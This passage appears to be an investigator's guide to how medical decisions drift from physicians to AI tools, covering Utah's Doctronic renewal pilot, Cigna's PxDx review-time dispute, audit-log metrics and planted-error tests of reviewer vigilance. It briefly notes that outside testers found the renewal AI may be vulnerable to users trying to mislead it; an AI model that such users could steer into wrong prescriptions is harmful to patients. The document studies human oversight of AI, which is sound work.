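A hospital can hand a decision to software without anyone deciding to do so. Suppose its written policy is that physicians decide whether to treat suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In January, the software only displays an alert. By December it starts treatment itself, and nobody has edited the policy. Four ordinary changes could produce this result, and each leaves a different record:

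- **March: the alert becomes a preselected order.** Physicians who agreed with an alert used to write an antibiotic order. Now the order appears already ticked, and those who disagree must untick it. The IT change request and the order's version history in the EHR give the date.
- **June: an analyst lowers the threshold.** The software now alerts at an estimated risk of 40% instead of 60%, and alerts rise from 20 to 50 a shift. The physician on call has 100 minutes for them, so the time for each falls from five minutes to two. The configuration log gives the date, and committee minutes may give the reason.
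- **September: the caseload rises.** The same physician takes on a second ward, alerts double to 100, and one minute remains for each. The software has not changed, so the evidence is in staff rosters and patient assignment lists.
- **November: an update adds automatic execution.** The software now orders blood tests and the first antibiotic dose unless the physician cancels them. The vendor's release notes date the feature, but the hospital may have installed it months before switching it on. The activation record is the one to find.

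A vendor may also replace the model behind a tool without changing the screen. The evidence is the model's version history and any notice the vendor sent under its contract. Old training slides and screenshots are useful evidence for all of these changes because they show what clinicians saw at the time.

The September change is the easiest of the four to miss, because an investigator who asks only about AI may never request the rosters. Working conditions can also matter legally. *When Telehealth Prescribing Becomes Drug Trafficking*, by the law firm AGG, warns telehealth companies that a clinician's signature on each prescription may not protect them. Prosecutors may treat refill automation, visit-length requirements and pay structures as evidence of intent if these lead to prescriptions without individual assessment. The warning concerns controlled substances, but the same records would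 help explain any decision made quickly.

### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah's pilot with Doctronic is unusual because the state and the company planned the transfer of control in writing. Zach Boyd, director of the state's AI policy office, told Fierce Healthcare that the office's core expertise is working out which professional lines to redraw "and how we tell when they move" (*Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*).

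The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how an AI system handles prescription renewals. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs an old prescription label or pill bottle. The software checks the details against Surescripts, a prescription database, and refers the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Otherwise, the AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent laboratory tests, then applies clinical guidelines to decide whether to renew.

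The AI is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. An earlier prescriber therefore chose the treatment, and the AI decides whether the patient should stay on it. That is still a clinical judgment, because the patient's kidney function may have worsened since the last prescription.

The agreement has three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each of the AI's decisions before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
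2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Dinsmore's summary omits the middle phase, which matters because the two transitions change different steps. After the first, physicians no longer approve renewals before release. After the second, they no longer check most completed renewals, unless the AI, the patient or the pharmacist refers a case to them.

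Even in Phase 1, the physician controls only part of the decision, because the AI has already collected the history and proposed the answer. An investigator should ask whether reviewers saw anything the AI had not gathered and whether they could contact the patient.

The name on the prescription doesn't help show when the change happened. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a licensed physician's name goes on every renewal, whether that physician approved it directly or only set the protocol that the AI follows. In the agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce certain conduct rules against a provider who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue, but the promise is hard to reconcile with the office's public assurance that licensing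 standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched".

The agreement provides better evidence because it requires Doctronic to log every decision point, identify AI-generated renewals to pharmacists, and report each month how often physicians agreed with the AI. Any change to the agreement must be in writing.

The state has already changed how the pilot moves to Phase 2. Originally, the whole pilot could move after 250 cases. Now each group of medicines moves separately, once it has reached 250 prescriptions and the office has approved the move. An investigator looking at a blood pressure renewal therefore needs the date on which that drug's group advanced, which may differ from the date for antidepressants. The office's public account does not include the date of the rule change, so the investigator would need to request the written amendment.

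### How far the pilot has moved

The pilot has moved more slowly than descriptions of "autonomous prescribing" suggest. It launched in January 2026, and about three months later the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the pilot was still in Phase 1. In July, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), physicians were still reviewing every refill order, though the company expected to move to full automation soon.

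The most recent figures come from Doctronic's reports to the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. From January through September, patients made 2,317 refill requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). In Phase 1, a physician also had to approve each renewal, so "completed by the AI" does not mean that no physician reviewed the prescription.

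With fewer than 600 prescriptions completed, at most two groups could have reached the required 250 each by the end of September, if the state counts only renewals that the AI completed. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. A group also needed the office's approval to leave Phase 1, and the office reports no approvals in its FAQ. On this evidence, most and perhaps all of the pilot was still in Phase 1.

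The first term ran only to October 2026, and any extension required a decision by the office. For a renewal after that date, an investigator should ask for the extension as well as the phase.

Early safety results are encouraging but limited. After three months, the office had received no reports of serious incidents, and Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate." Outside testers found that the system may be vulnerable to users who try to mislead it. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

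Utah state officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This would be a strong result if the physicians judged each case before seeing the AI's recommendation, but if they saw it first, some of the agreement could be deference to the AI.

### The medical board's objections

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They worried that the AI would authorize refills without the necessary clinical oversight, and that automatic renewal could miss side effects and drug interactions. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, they also argued that the board was best placed to judge whether a refill decision met the standard of care. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told the Associated Press that he and his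 colleagues had learned about the pilot from the news.

The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It mainly argued that the pilot was in Phase 1, so a physician reviewed every refill and the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care". Officials added that they received monthly reports, could change or cancel the pilot at any time, and had consulted several medical professionals before launch. They also criticized the board members for writing the letter outside a public meeting, and invited the board to help review the data.

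The reply is persuasive about the risk in April but less so about the later phases, which have no physician review before release and which mainly concerned the board. Officials answered that the AI must first prove safe in the earlier phases. But the signed agreement sets no minimum for how often physicians must agree with the AI, although it lists that rate as a benchmark.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board in May. It argued that high volumes can turn physician supervision into rubber-stamping, which would undermine Phase 1 too. It asked for records of when physicians intervene, override or reject the AI's output, and of what information the AI relied on. Those records would help resolve the dispute because they could show whether physicians doing "100% review" used their judgment or only approved the output.

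The state has since given physicians a larger role in vetting proposals. The board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the policy office. Officials have also arranged for a third party to validate Doctronic's data. They have removed two drugs from its list, butalbital (for headaches) and flecainide (for abnormal heart rhythms).

### Utah's later pilots

Utah approved three more pilots in October 2026. All three could eventually provide care plans or medication without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that they cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The companies are Nolla Health, August AI and Expect Fitness, respectively.

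Utah had separately authorized Legion Health to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Legion had not started by December 2 but still planned to launch this year, according to *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026).

Legion's and Nolla's terms specify more precisely than Doctronic's what the AI must achieve before physicians reduce their involvement. The Legion figures below come from a Utah Department of Commerce briefing, and the Nolla figures from the policy office's FAQ.

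| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's task** | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Diagnose and treat mild acne |
| **Review before release** | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | Every prescription, by two physicians |
| **Agreement needed to move on** | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |
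| **Review of cases after release** | All decisions for the next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement required | Weekly |
| **Later sampling** | 5% to 10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

Legion's first threshold allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. Doctronic has reported 97% agreement with physicians, which would miss that threshold but meet Nolla's. The comparison is rough because Doctronic's figure is self-reported and the companies may count disagreements differently.

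Nolla's AI enters the decision earlier than the refill tools do. No previous prescriber has chosen a drug, so the AI assesses the patient, grades the acne and recommends a treatment from a short list of creams and gels. The rules exclude severe acne, but the software applies this exclusion using a severity score, so it may not trigger if the AI grades a severe case as mild. Two physicians could catch the mistake in the first stage, but in the last stage a physician might see it only if the case fell into the monthly sample or the patient complained.

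## What review times, edits and override rates show

Most investigators have to start with records created for other purposes. The EHR audit log shows who opened, changed or signed what, and when. AI vendors may also keep each draft, which investigators can compare with the signed version. They can use these records to calculate how long a review took, how much the clinician changed and how often clinicians rejected the AI's proposals.

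These records are better at ruling out a review than at proving one. If the audit log shows that an oncologist never opened a patient's earlier orders before she signed the chemotherapy plan, she can't have compared the drafted dose with those orders, unless they appeared on another screen or she had read them on an earlier day. If she did open them, she may have read them closely or been distracted while they were on the screen. What she opened is often more informative than how long she spent.

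| Measure | How to calculate it | What a low figure suggests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Time from opening the AI's output to signing, with or without idle time | The clinician did not read the output | The clinician already knew the case |
| Share of words changed | Words added, deleted or replaced, divided by words in the finished note | The clinician accepted the draft as it stood | The draft was good, or the clinician edited it in another program |
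| Draft use | Drafts used, divided by drafts produced or by replies sent | Clinicians write their own replies | Nobody looked at the drafts |
| Override rate | Outputs rejected or changed, divided by outputs shown | Clinicians defer to the AI | The outputs were right, or clinicians corrected them later by another route |

### How long a review took

The same review can look careful or careless depending on how the software measures time. Suppose a physician opens an AI-drafted note and reads it for 90 seconds without touching the keyboard or mouse. She corrects a dose, leaves for 20 minutes to see another patient, comes back, fixes a spelling mistake and signs 30 seconds later. She gave the note about two minutes of attention, but three common measures give other answers:

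- **Opening to signature:** 22 minutes.
- **First edit to last edit:** 20 minutes. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, used this measure in Sweden.
- **Active editing:** about 30 seconds. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, used this measure in 14 US emergency departments. It runs from the first keystroke or cursor placement to the signature, and leaves out any period of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity.

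Active editing time therefore undercounts the review time of clinicians who read first and edit afterwards. Kashiouris and colleagues also excluded notes that contained text but had zero seconds of editing, because they considered the value implausible. That may be sensible in a study of workload, but an investigator looking for unread notes would want to see them. In the remaining notes, clinicians spent about as long editing AI drafts as revising ordinary notes. This is mildly reassuring, but it can't show how many drafts clinicians signed without editing them.

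Equipment and the type of visit also affect the times. In the Swedish study, editing on a phone took about twice as long as on a desktop computer, and notes on telephone appointments took 55% less time than notes on in-person visits. A longer time therefore does not necessarily mean that a physician reviewed the note more carefully.

Reading speed gives a rough minimum for review time. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, assumed that physicians read 238 words a minute, a typical adult speed. The median AI draft in their Melbourne hospital had 168 words, which would take about 42 seconds to read. Physicians can skim a familiar format faster than that, but one who signs after five seconds is unlikely to have read the whole draft. Checking the draft against the chart would take longer.

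A reviewer's workload can also limit how many files she could have read. Suppose an insurer's reviewer signs 480 denials in an eight-hour day, an average of one per minute. If each file takes 12 minutes to read, she could read at most 40 that day. She therefore signed at least 440 of the denials without reading the whole file that day.

This calculation doesn't show which files she read. She may have spent six hours reading 30 of them properly, then signed the other 450 in the remaining two hours, at 16 seconds each. An investigator looking into one patient's denial therefore needs the time spent on that denial as well as the average. The 12-minute figure also needs evidence, such as timings of several qualified reviewers on a sample of the same files. If a nurse prepared an accurate extract of each file, the reviewer may have needed less than 12 minutes, but the investigator would then have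 to ask what the nurse left out.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known dispute over review times concerns PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", a system used by the US insurer Cigna. The software flags claims whose diagnosis codes don't match Cigna's coverage policy for the treatment and sends them to company doctors, called medical directors, for sign-off. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica for its investigation *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023). According to *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the investigation cited company documents in reporting that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

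At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one doctor. At one minute each, they would take 5,000 hours.

An average of 1.2 seconds per claim may reflect doctors signing claims in batches rather than looking at each one for 1.2 seconds. The patients who sued Cigna allege that its doctors denied claims in batches of hundreds or thousands. A doctor who studied a list of 500 claims for ten minutes and then signed them all would average 1.2 seconds per claim. To interpret the figure, an investigator would need to know how Cigna calculated it and what the doctors had on their screens.

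Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure and the description of PxDx. In a statement that Hilton quotes, the company called PxDx a simple process for speeding up payment for common, relatively low-cost care, "not powered by AI or an algorithm". It added that PxDx does not deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, Cigna's lawyers called the figure inaccurate. They said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before approving a denial.

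By Cigna's account, the doctors compared a claim with a policy and did not need to study the patient's full medical file. Such a check can be quick, but the simpler it is, the less it depends on a doctor's judgment, because the policy already determines the answer when the codes don't match. A doctor can defer to a simple rule as easily as to a language model, though whether code-matching counts as AI may affect which laws apply.

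The latest ruling on the substance of the case is the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* of March 31, 2025. According to the complaint, the patients' insurance policies stated that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used the software, but Judge Dale Drozd held that the plan's wording plainly rules out leaving the decision to an algorithm "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

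He therefore let a claim proceed that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty to run the plans according to their terms and in the members' interest. He dismissed a separate claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

The court rejected the argument that a doctor's click is enough to make the decision the doctor's. But it was interpreting the wording of particular insurance plans, and it did not find that the reviews took 1.2 seconds, because at that stage of a lawsuit the court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. Cigna (2025) has since denied, in its formal answer, that any of its decisions on these patients' claims violated ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits.

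The two sides were still collecting evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the court had scheduled a trial for November 2027.

The judge held that three of the six patients could not sue over the use of PxDx because they offered no evidence that it was used on their claims. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider, and these three patients' claims had no such letters. An investigator should find a record that links the particular case to the software before measuring how fast a reviewer worked.

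### When a fast approval is proper

A physician may do most of the thinking behind a decision before the review timer starts. One who saw a patient ten minutes ago may need only a few seconds to check a short note about the visit. Another may renew a blood pressure drug in 15 seconds because she went through the patient's laboratory results that morning. The audit log may show some of this earlier work if the investigator looks at the whole day or week instead of the minute before the signature.

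Comparing a physician's review times on easy and hard cases helps distinguish efficiency from inattention. If she spends 15 seconds on routine renewals and six minutes on patients with failing kidneys, she is probably noticing the difference, but if she spends 15 seconds on both, she probably isn't reading the hard ones. Someone other than the AI should sort the cases into easy and hard, because a physician who slows down only when the software flags a case is still relying on the software to find the problems.

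### What clinicians changed

An investigator who has both the AI's draft and the signed note can count the differences. In a pilot at UC Davis Health in California, 31 physicians used an AI scribe to create 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The vendor counted every word added, deleted or replaced and divided the total by the number of words in the finished note (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*).

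Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply this measure for only 960 of the 7,545 notes, about one in eight. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in those notes, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 143 of the 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for all 7,545 notes, particularly because nearly all of the 960 came from family practice and internal medicine.

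Measuring edits by the share of words changed gives every word the same weight. If the oncologist corrects the overdose in a 200-word plan, she changes one number, or 0.5% of the text. If she instead adds 20 words of courtesies and leaves the overdose in place, she changes about 9%, and her review looks far more thorough by this measure.

An unedited note may also be a good one. The UC Davis physicians assessed 356 of the drafts for errors and found no problems in 68% of them. With that many sound drafts, every unedited note may have needed no edits. But 5.3% of the assessed drafts contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a wrong dose or a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who didn't have it, so some of the unedited notes may have needed correction. An auditor would have to compare them with recordings or other evidence of the visits to find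 out.

The types of edits are more informative than the number. At UC Irvine, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts and final versions of 200 notes word by word, then classified 713 edited passages. One passage could fall into several categories:

| What the edit changed | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Orders, tests and procedures | 40.0% |
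| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Terminology | 11.6% |
| Language style | 7.2% |

Many of these edits took clinical knowledge. One clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with 500 mg. Even changing "due to" to "likely due to" can matter, because it makes a diagnosis less certain. These results are good evidence that clinicians who edit are often thinking about the patient. But the researchers chose only notes that clinicians had edited, so the results don't show how often clinicians sign without reading.

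Comparing the draft and final note with a transcript of the visit can show more. Akhlaghi and colleagues could do this for 248 emergency department visits because markers in the record showed where each AI-generated note began and ended. Physicians added 18,140 words and deleted only 2,274, and in the median note they deleted none. Most additions restored something from the transcript that the AI had left out. But in the management plans, 45 of 193 additions (23%) were not in the transcript. Material in neither the transcript nor the draft is fairly strong evidence that the physician contributed something, though it could have come from a colleague or another part of the chart.

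The transcript also matters because an AI scribe mostly writes down what people said. If a physician tells the patient, "We'll halve the dose," and the scribe records it correctly, the physician made that decision even if she never edits the note. An unedited treatment plan that the AI proposed gives much more reason to suspect that the AI made the decision. An auditor should not combine scribe notes and AI-proposed plans in one "acceptance rate".

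### Notes with no recorded edits

The Swedish scribe study shows how easily unedited notes can disappear from the statistics. Sanmark and colleagues began with 376,596 notes from clinics run by the healthcare company Capio. They removed 138,196 notes with no recorded edits and 2,247 with editing times over three hours, which left the 236,153 notes in the paper's title. The notes with no recorded edits made up 36.7% of the original total, although the paper's discussion says about 42%.

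The researchers excluded these notes because they couldn't tell what had happened to them. Follow-up conversations with users suggested three possibilities. Some clinicians put the note into the patient's record exactly as the AI wrote it. Some edited it only after transferring it to the EHR, where the scribe's software could not record the changes. Others abandoned it and wrote their own. The first group may have deferred to the AI, while the third rejected its work, yet both appear in the scribe's data as zero edits.

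Capio's system records whether a clinician transferred each note to the EHR, but the researchers did not have that information for individual notes. An investigator may be able to get it and match it with the EHR's version history, which would show which notes clinicians used and whether they changed them later. Some of the researchers have ties to the scribe's vendor, but the one who ran the statistics does not.

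The study offers some evidence that clinicians don't become careless as they get used to a scribe. Among edited notes, the median editing time was 84.0 seconds in a clinician's first two months with the scribe and 84.5 seconds afterwards. The share of notes with no recorded edits also barely changed, from 42.4% to 41.2%. These figures don't prove that clinicians stayed equally attentive, but a sharp fall in editing time would have suggested that they were becoming less careful.

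### Message drafts that clinicians did not use

Clinicians seem much less willing to accept AI drafts of replies to patients. Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, used EHR audit logs to follow 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York City health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the AI model's instructions (prompts). An earlier pilot at Stanford had a similar average of 20%, according to HealthDay's *AI-Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages Are Feasible, Usable* (2024).

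The New York system produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so the meaning of the 19.4% figure depends on its denominator. If it is a share of all drafts, professionals used a draft in nearly every reply they sent, because they replied to only about 20% of messages. If it is a share of replies, they ignored the draft about four times in five, so they were clearly not accepting whatever the AI produced. The study describes use as low, which fits the second reading, but an auditor who receives such a figure from a vendor should ask what it was divided by.

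Low use doesn't prove that anyone judged the drafts bad, either. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* suggests that the drafts may have fitted poorly into clinicians' work and that reviewing a constant stream of them takes effort. Some clinicians may have stopped looking at them.

A low overall rate of draft use also doesn't show how carefully clinicians checked the drafts they used. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians at UC San Diego, found that physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading messages, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. The extra reading time suggests that they read the drafts, but they may not have checked them against the chart. To investigate one reply, an auditor needs the draft, the text the clinician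 sent, and a list of what the clinician opened in between.

### Why an override rate needs an error rate

An override rate is the share of the AI's outputs that clinicians rejected or changed. The rate alone is weak evidence of whether they defer to the AI. If clinicians override 2% of outputs and 2% are wrong, they may have caught every mistake.

If instead 10% of outputs are wrong and clinicians still override 2%, they accept between eight and ten wrong outputs in every 100. They accept eight if both overridden outputs were wrong, and ten if both were correct. They therefore catch at most one error in five.

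The share of outputs that are wrong and accepted is at least the error rate minus the override rate. When the override rate equals or exceeds the error rate, this minimum is zero, which does not prove safety. Clinicians could override 10% of outputs and still miss every error if they overrode only correct outputs.

The AI's error rate has to be measured separately from overrides. One way is to ask qualified clinicians to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer or the original clinician's. The error rate and the override rate must cover the same kind of case and the same software version. They must also use the same definition of "wrong", because clinicians may deliberately leave a harmless spelling mistake uncorrected. A test with planted errors can measure more directly how many mistakes reviewers catch.

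The EHR may also miss some overrides. A physician who accepts a drafted order and then phones the pharmacy to change the dose has corrected the AI, but the software may count the order as accepted. The EHR can overcount overrides if it requires clinicians to reject a draft before making a small change. Before relying on an override rate, an investigator should try a few typical corrections in a test version of the system and see what it records.

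### What happens when these figures become targets

Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring how many notes physicians leave unedited or edit heavily, so that a hospital can notice early if physicians become less vigilant. This is sensible as long as clinicians have no reason to alter the numbers. Capio's managers can already monitor how often clinicians edit and transfer notes. Its scribe also imposes a review period before a clinician can transfer a note, which prevents instant transfers but doesn't ensure that the clinician reads the note.

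Suppose a hospital requires clinicians to spend at least 60 seconds on each AI-drafted plan. A clinician who would have signed after 15 seconds can open the plan, answer a message on another screen and sign after 61. The recorded review time quadruples, but the plan gets no more attention. Excluding idle time from the count helps only slightly, because the clinician can move the mouse now and then.

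A target for overrides can also encourage needless changes. If managers expect clinicians to change at least 5% of outputs, a clinician can meet the target by replacing "patient reports" with "patient states" in one plan out of 20. Worse, a clinician who is short of overrides at the end of the month might reject a correct recommendation. Speed targets discourage review, because an insurer that ranks its reviewers by cases completed per hour penalizes those who take the time to open the file.

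An investigator should ask whether clinicians had targets for review times or edits, when those targets began and whether pay depended on them. If individual reviews used to take anywhere from five seconds to ten minutes, and most now end between 60 and 65 seconds, clinicians are probably timing them to meet a target. A sudden increase in wording changes, with no increase in changes to drugs, doses or orders, can be a sign that clinicians are making edits for the same reason.

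## Testing reviewers with known errors

Ordinary records can't show what a reviewer would have done if the AI had been wrong. To find out, an investigator can plant known errors in the AI output that reviewers see and count how many they catch.

In the oncologist's case, a test could recreate the original failure. The tester takes an old chart in which a colleague reduced a dose, deletes the reduction from the AI's summary, and raises the drafted dose to match. An oncologist who compares the draft with the earlier orders will find the mistake, but one who reads only the draft and the summary probably won't, because the two agree.

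### How to run the test

The errors should be ones the software really makes, which a tester can collect from incident reports and from drafts that clinicians corrected. Reviewers must also be able to find them. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the registration of a trial discussed below, specifies errors that are "subtle yet clinically significant" but that trained doctors should be able to identify. A tester can check this by telling a few clinicians that every output contains a mistake and asking them to find it. If they can't find it with the information that reviewers normally have, the error can't be used to test whether reviewers are paying attention.

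A test needs several kinds of error, because some are much harder to catch. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied dermatology physicians using an AI tool that cites its sources. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Physicians who thought none of the citations supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions. Those who thought at least one citation supported it kept their own answer in only 8 of 23. If a hospital's tool cites sources, some of the planted errors should come with convincing citations.

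*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 radiologists were more likely to follow wrong advice when the AI presented it as a list of possible diagnoses. Testers should therefore use the same screens and format that reviewers use at work.

The tester then mixes the faulty outputs with correct ones in random order. Errors should be fairly rare, because reviewers who find a mistake in every second case will start looking for the next one. But rarer errors make the test slower. With one planted error in every 50 outputs, reviewers must review 2,000 outputs to see 40 errors.

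Reviewers should probably know that their department runs tests, but they must not know when a test is under way or which outputs are faulty. Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know who gave them. The tester should decide beforehand what counts as catching an error. Correcting the error, rejecting the output or asking a colleague about the error should count, but rewording another sentence should not.

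Testers also need to count false corrections, where a reviewer rejects a correct output or makes it wrong. Suppose a department's reviewers see 400 AI-drafted treatment plans, 40 of them with planted errors:

| | Corrected or rejected | Signed as it stood, or with the error still in it |
|---|---|---|
| **40 faulty plans** | 14 catches | 26 misses |
| **360 correct plans** | 9 false corrections | 351 properly accepted |

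These reviewers caught 35% of the errors and wrongly changed 2.5% of the correct plans. The catch rate means little without the rate of wrong changes, because a reviewer who rejected all 400 plans would catch every error.

The safest place for the test is a copy of the EHR that contains only invented patients. Testing in the live system is more realistic, but an error that a reviewer misses there becomes a signed order. A hospital that tests in the live system should use invented patients, block their orders from reaching the pharmacy or laboratory, and have someone with a list of the planted errors ready to stop the test. An insurer can take old requests that clearly met its criteria, attach an AI recommendation to deny each one, and count how many of those recommendations its reviewers reject, without sending anyone a letter.

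### Faulty drafts of messages to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and the average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one physician addressed all four errors.

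The errors were a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that only five physicians noticed the ketoacidosis error.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in.

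In a survey after the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, reviewers may do even worse at work, where errors are probably rarer than four in 18 drafts.

The study was small, and not every miss was a case of deference. A physician who didn't know that the vaccination advice had changed might have given the same outdated advice in a reply she wrote herself. Lack of knowledge is a less plausible explanation for missing the child's symptoms, because most primary care physicians would be expected to recognize them.

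*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study with an even lower catch rate. In simulated encounters, junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, and they did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. More experienced doctors might have caught more.

Asking reviewers whether the AI is reliable can't replace testing them. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

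### The trial of AI-trained physicians

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan tested 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They published the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations available to half of the physicians, and in none of those available to the other half. About 70% of physicians in both groups chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

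Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. According to *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, their final diagnosis and sensible next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the group without planted errors and 73.3% in the group with them.

The raw gap between those averages is 11.6 percentage points, but the published effect is 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The published figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other differences that could have affected the scores. With groups of only 22, one group can easily end up with slightly stronger physicians by chance. If that was the group that saw errors, the raw gap understates the harm, which could explain why the adjusted effect is larger.

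Both figures probably understate how much a faulty recommendation lowered the score on its case, because they average over six cases and only three had planted errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors would be twice as large, about 23 points before adjustment and 28 after.

The score measures more than whether physicians caught the errors, however. A physician could reject the AI's diagnosis and still lose points for listing too little evidence against it. The results for the final diagnosis alone are closer to what an investigator wants to know. They averaged 90.5% without planted errors and 76.1% with them.

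### Adding accuracy and confidence cues

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues then tested whether warnings would help. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again put errors into three. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a confidence rating and a traffic light.

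Three AI models set the color of the light. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, each model rated its confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85% and the models give ratings of 90%, 80% and 70%, the average is 80% and the light is red.

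The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, though the true benefit could be small. The figure also combines cases with faulty and correct recommendations, so it doesn't show how many more errors the physicians caught. Some of the gain may have come from physicians following correct recommendations more readily when the light wasn't red.

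The traffic light is also AI output, and if all three models make the same mistake, it may be green when a physician most needs a warning. To find out how a department reviewed AI output last year, an investigator should include such cues in the test only if reviewers had them then.

### Whether AI misleads physicians more than other sources do

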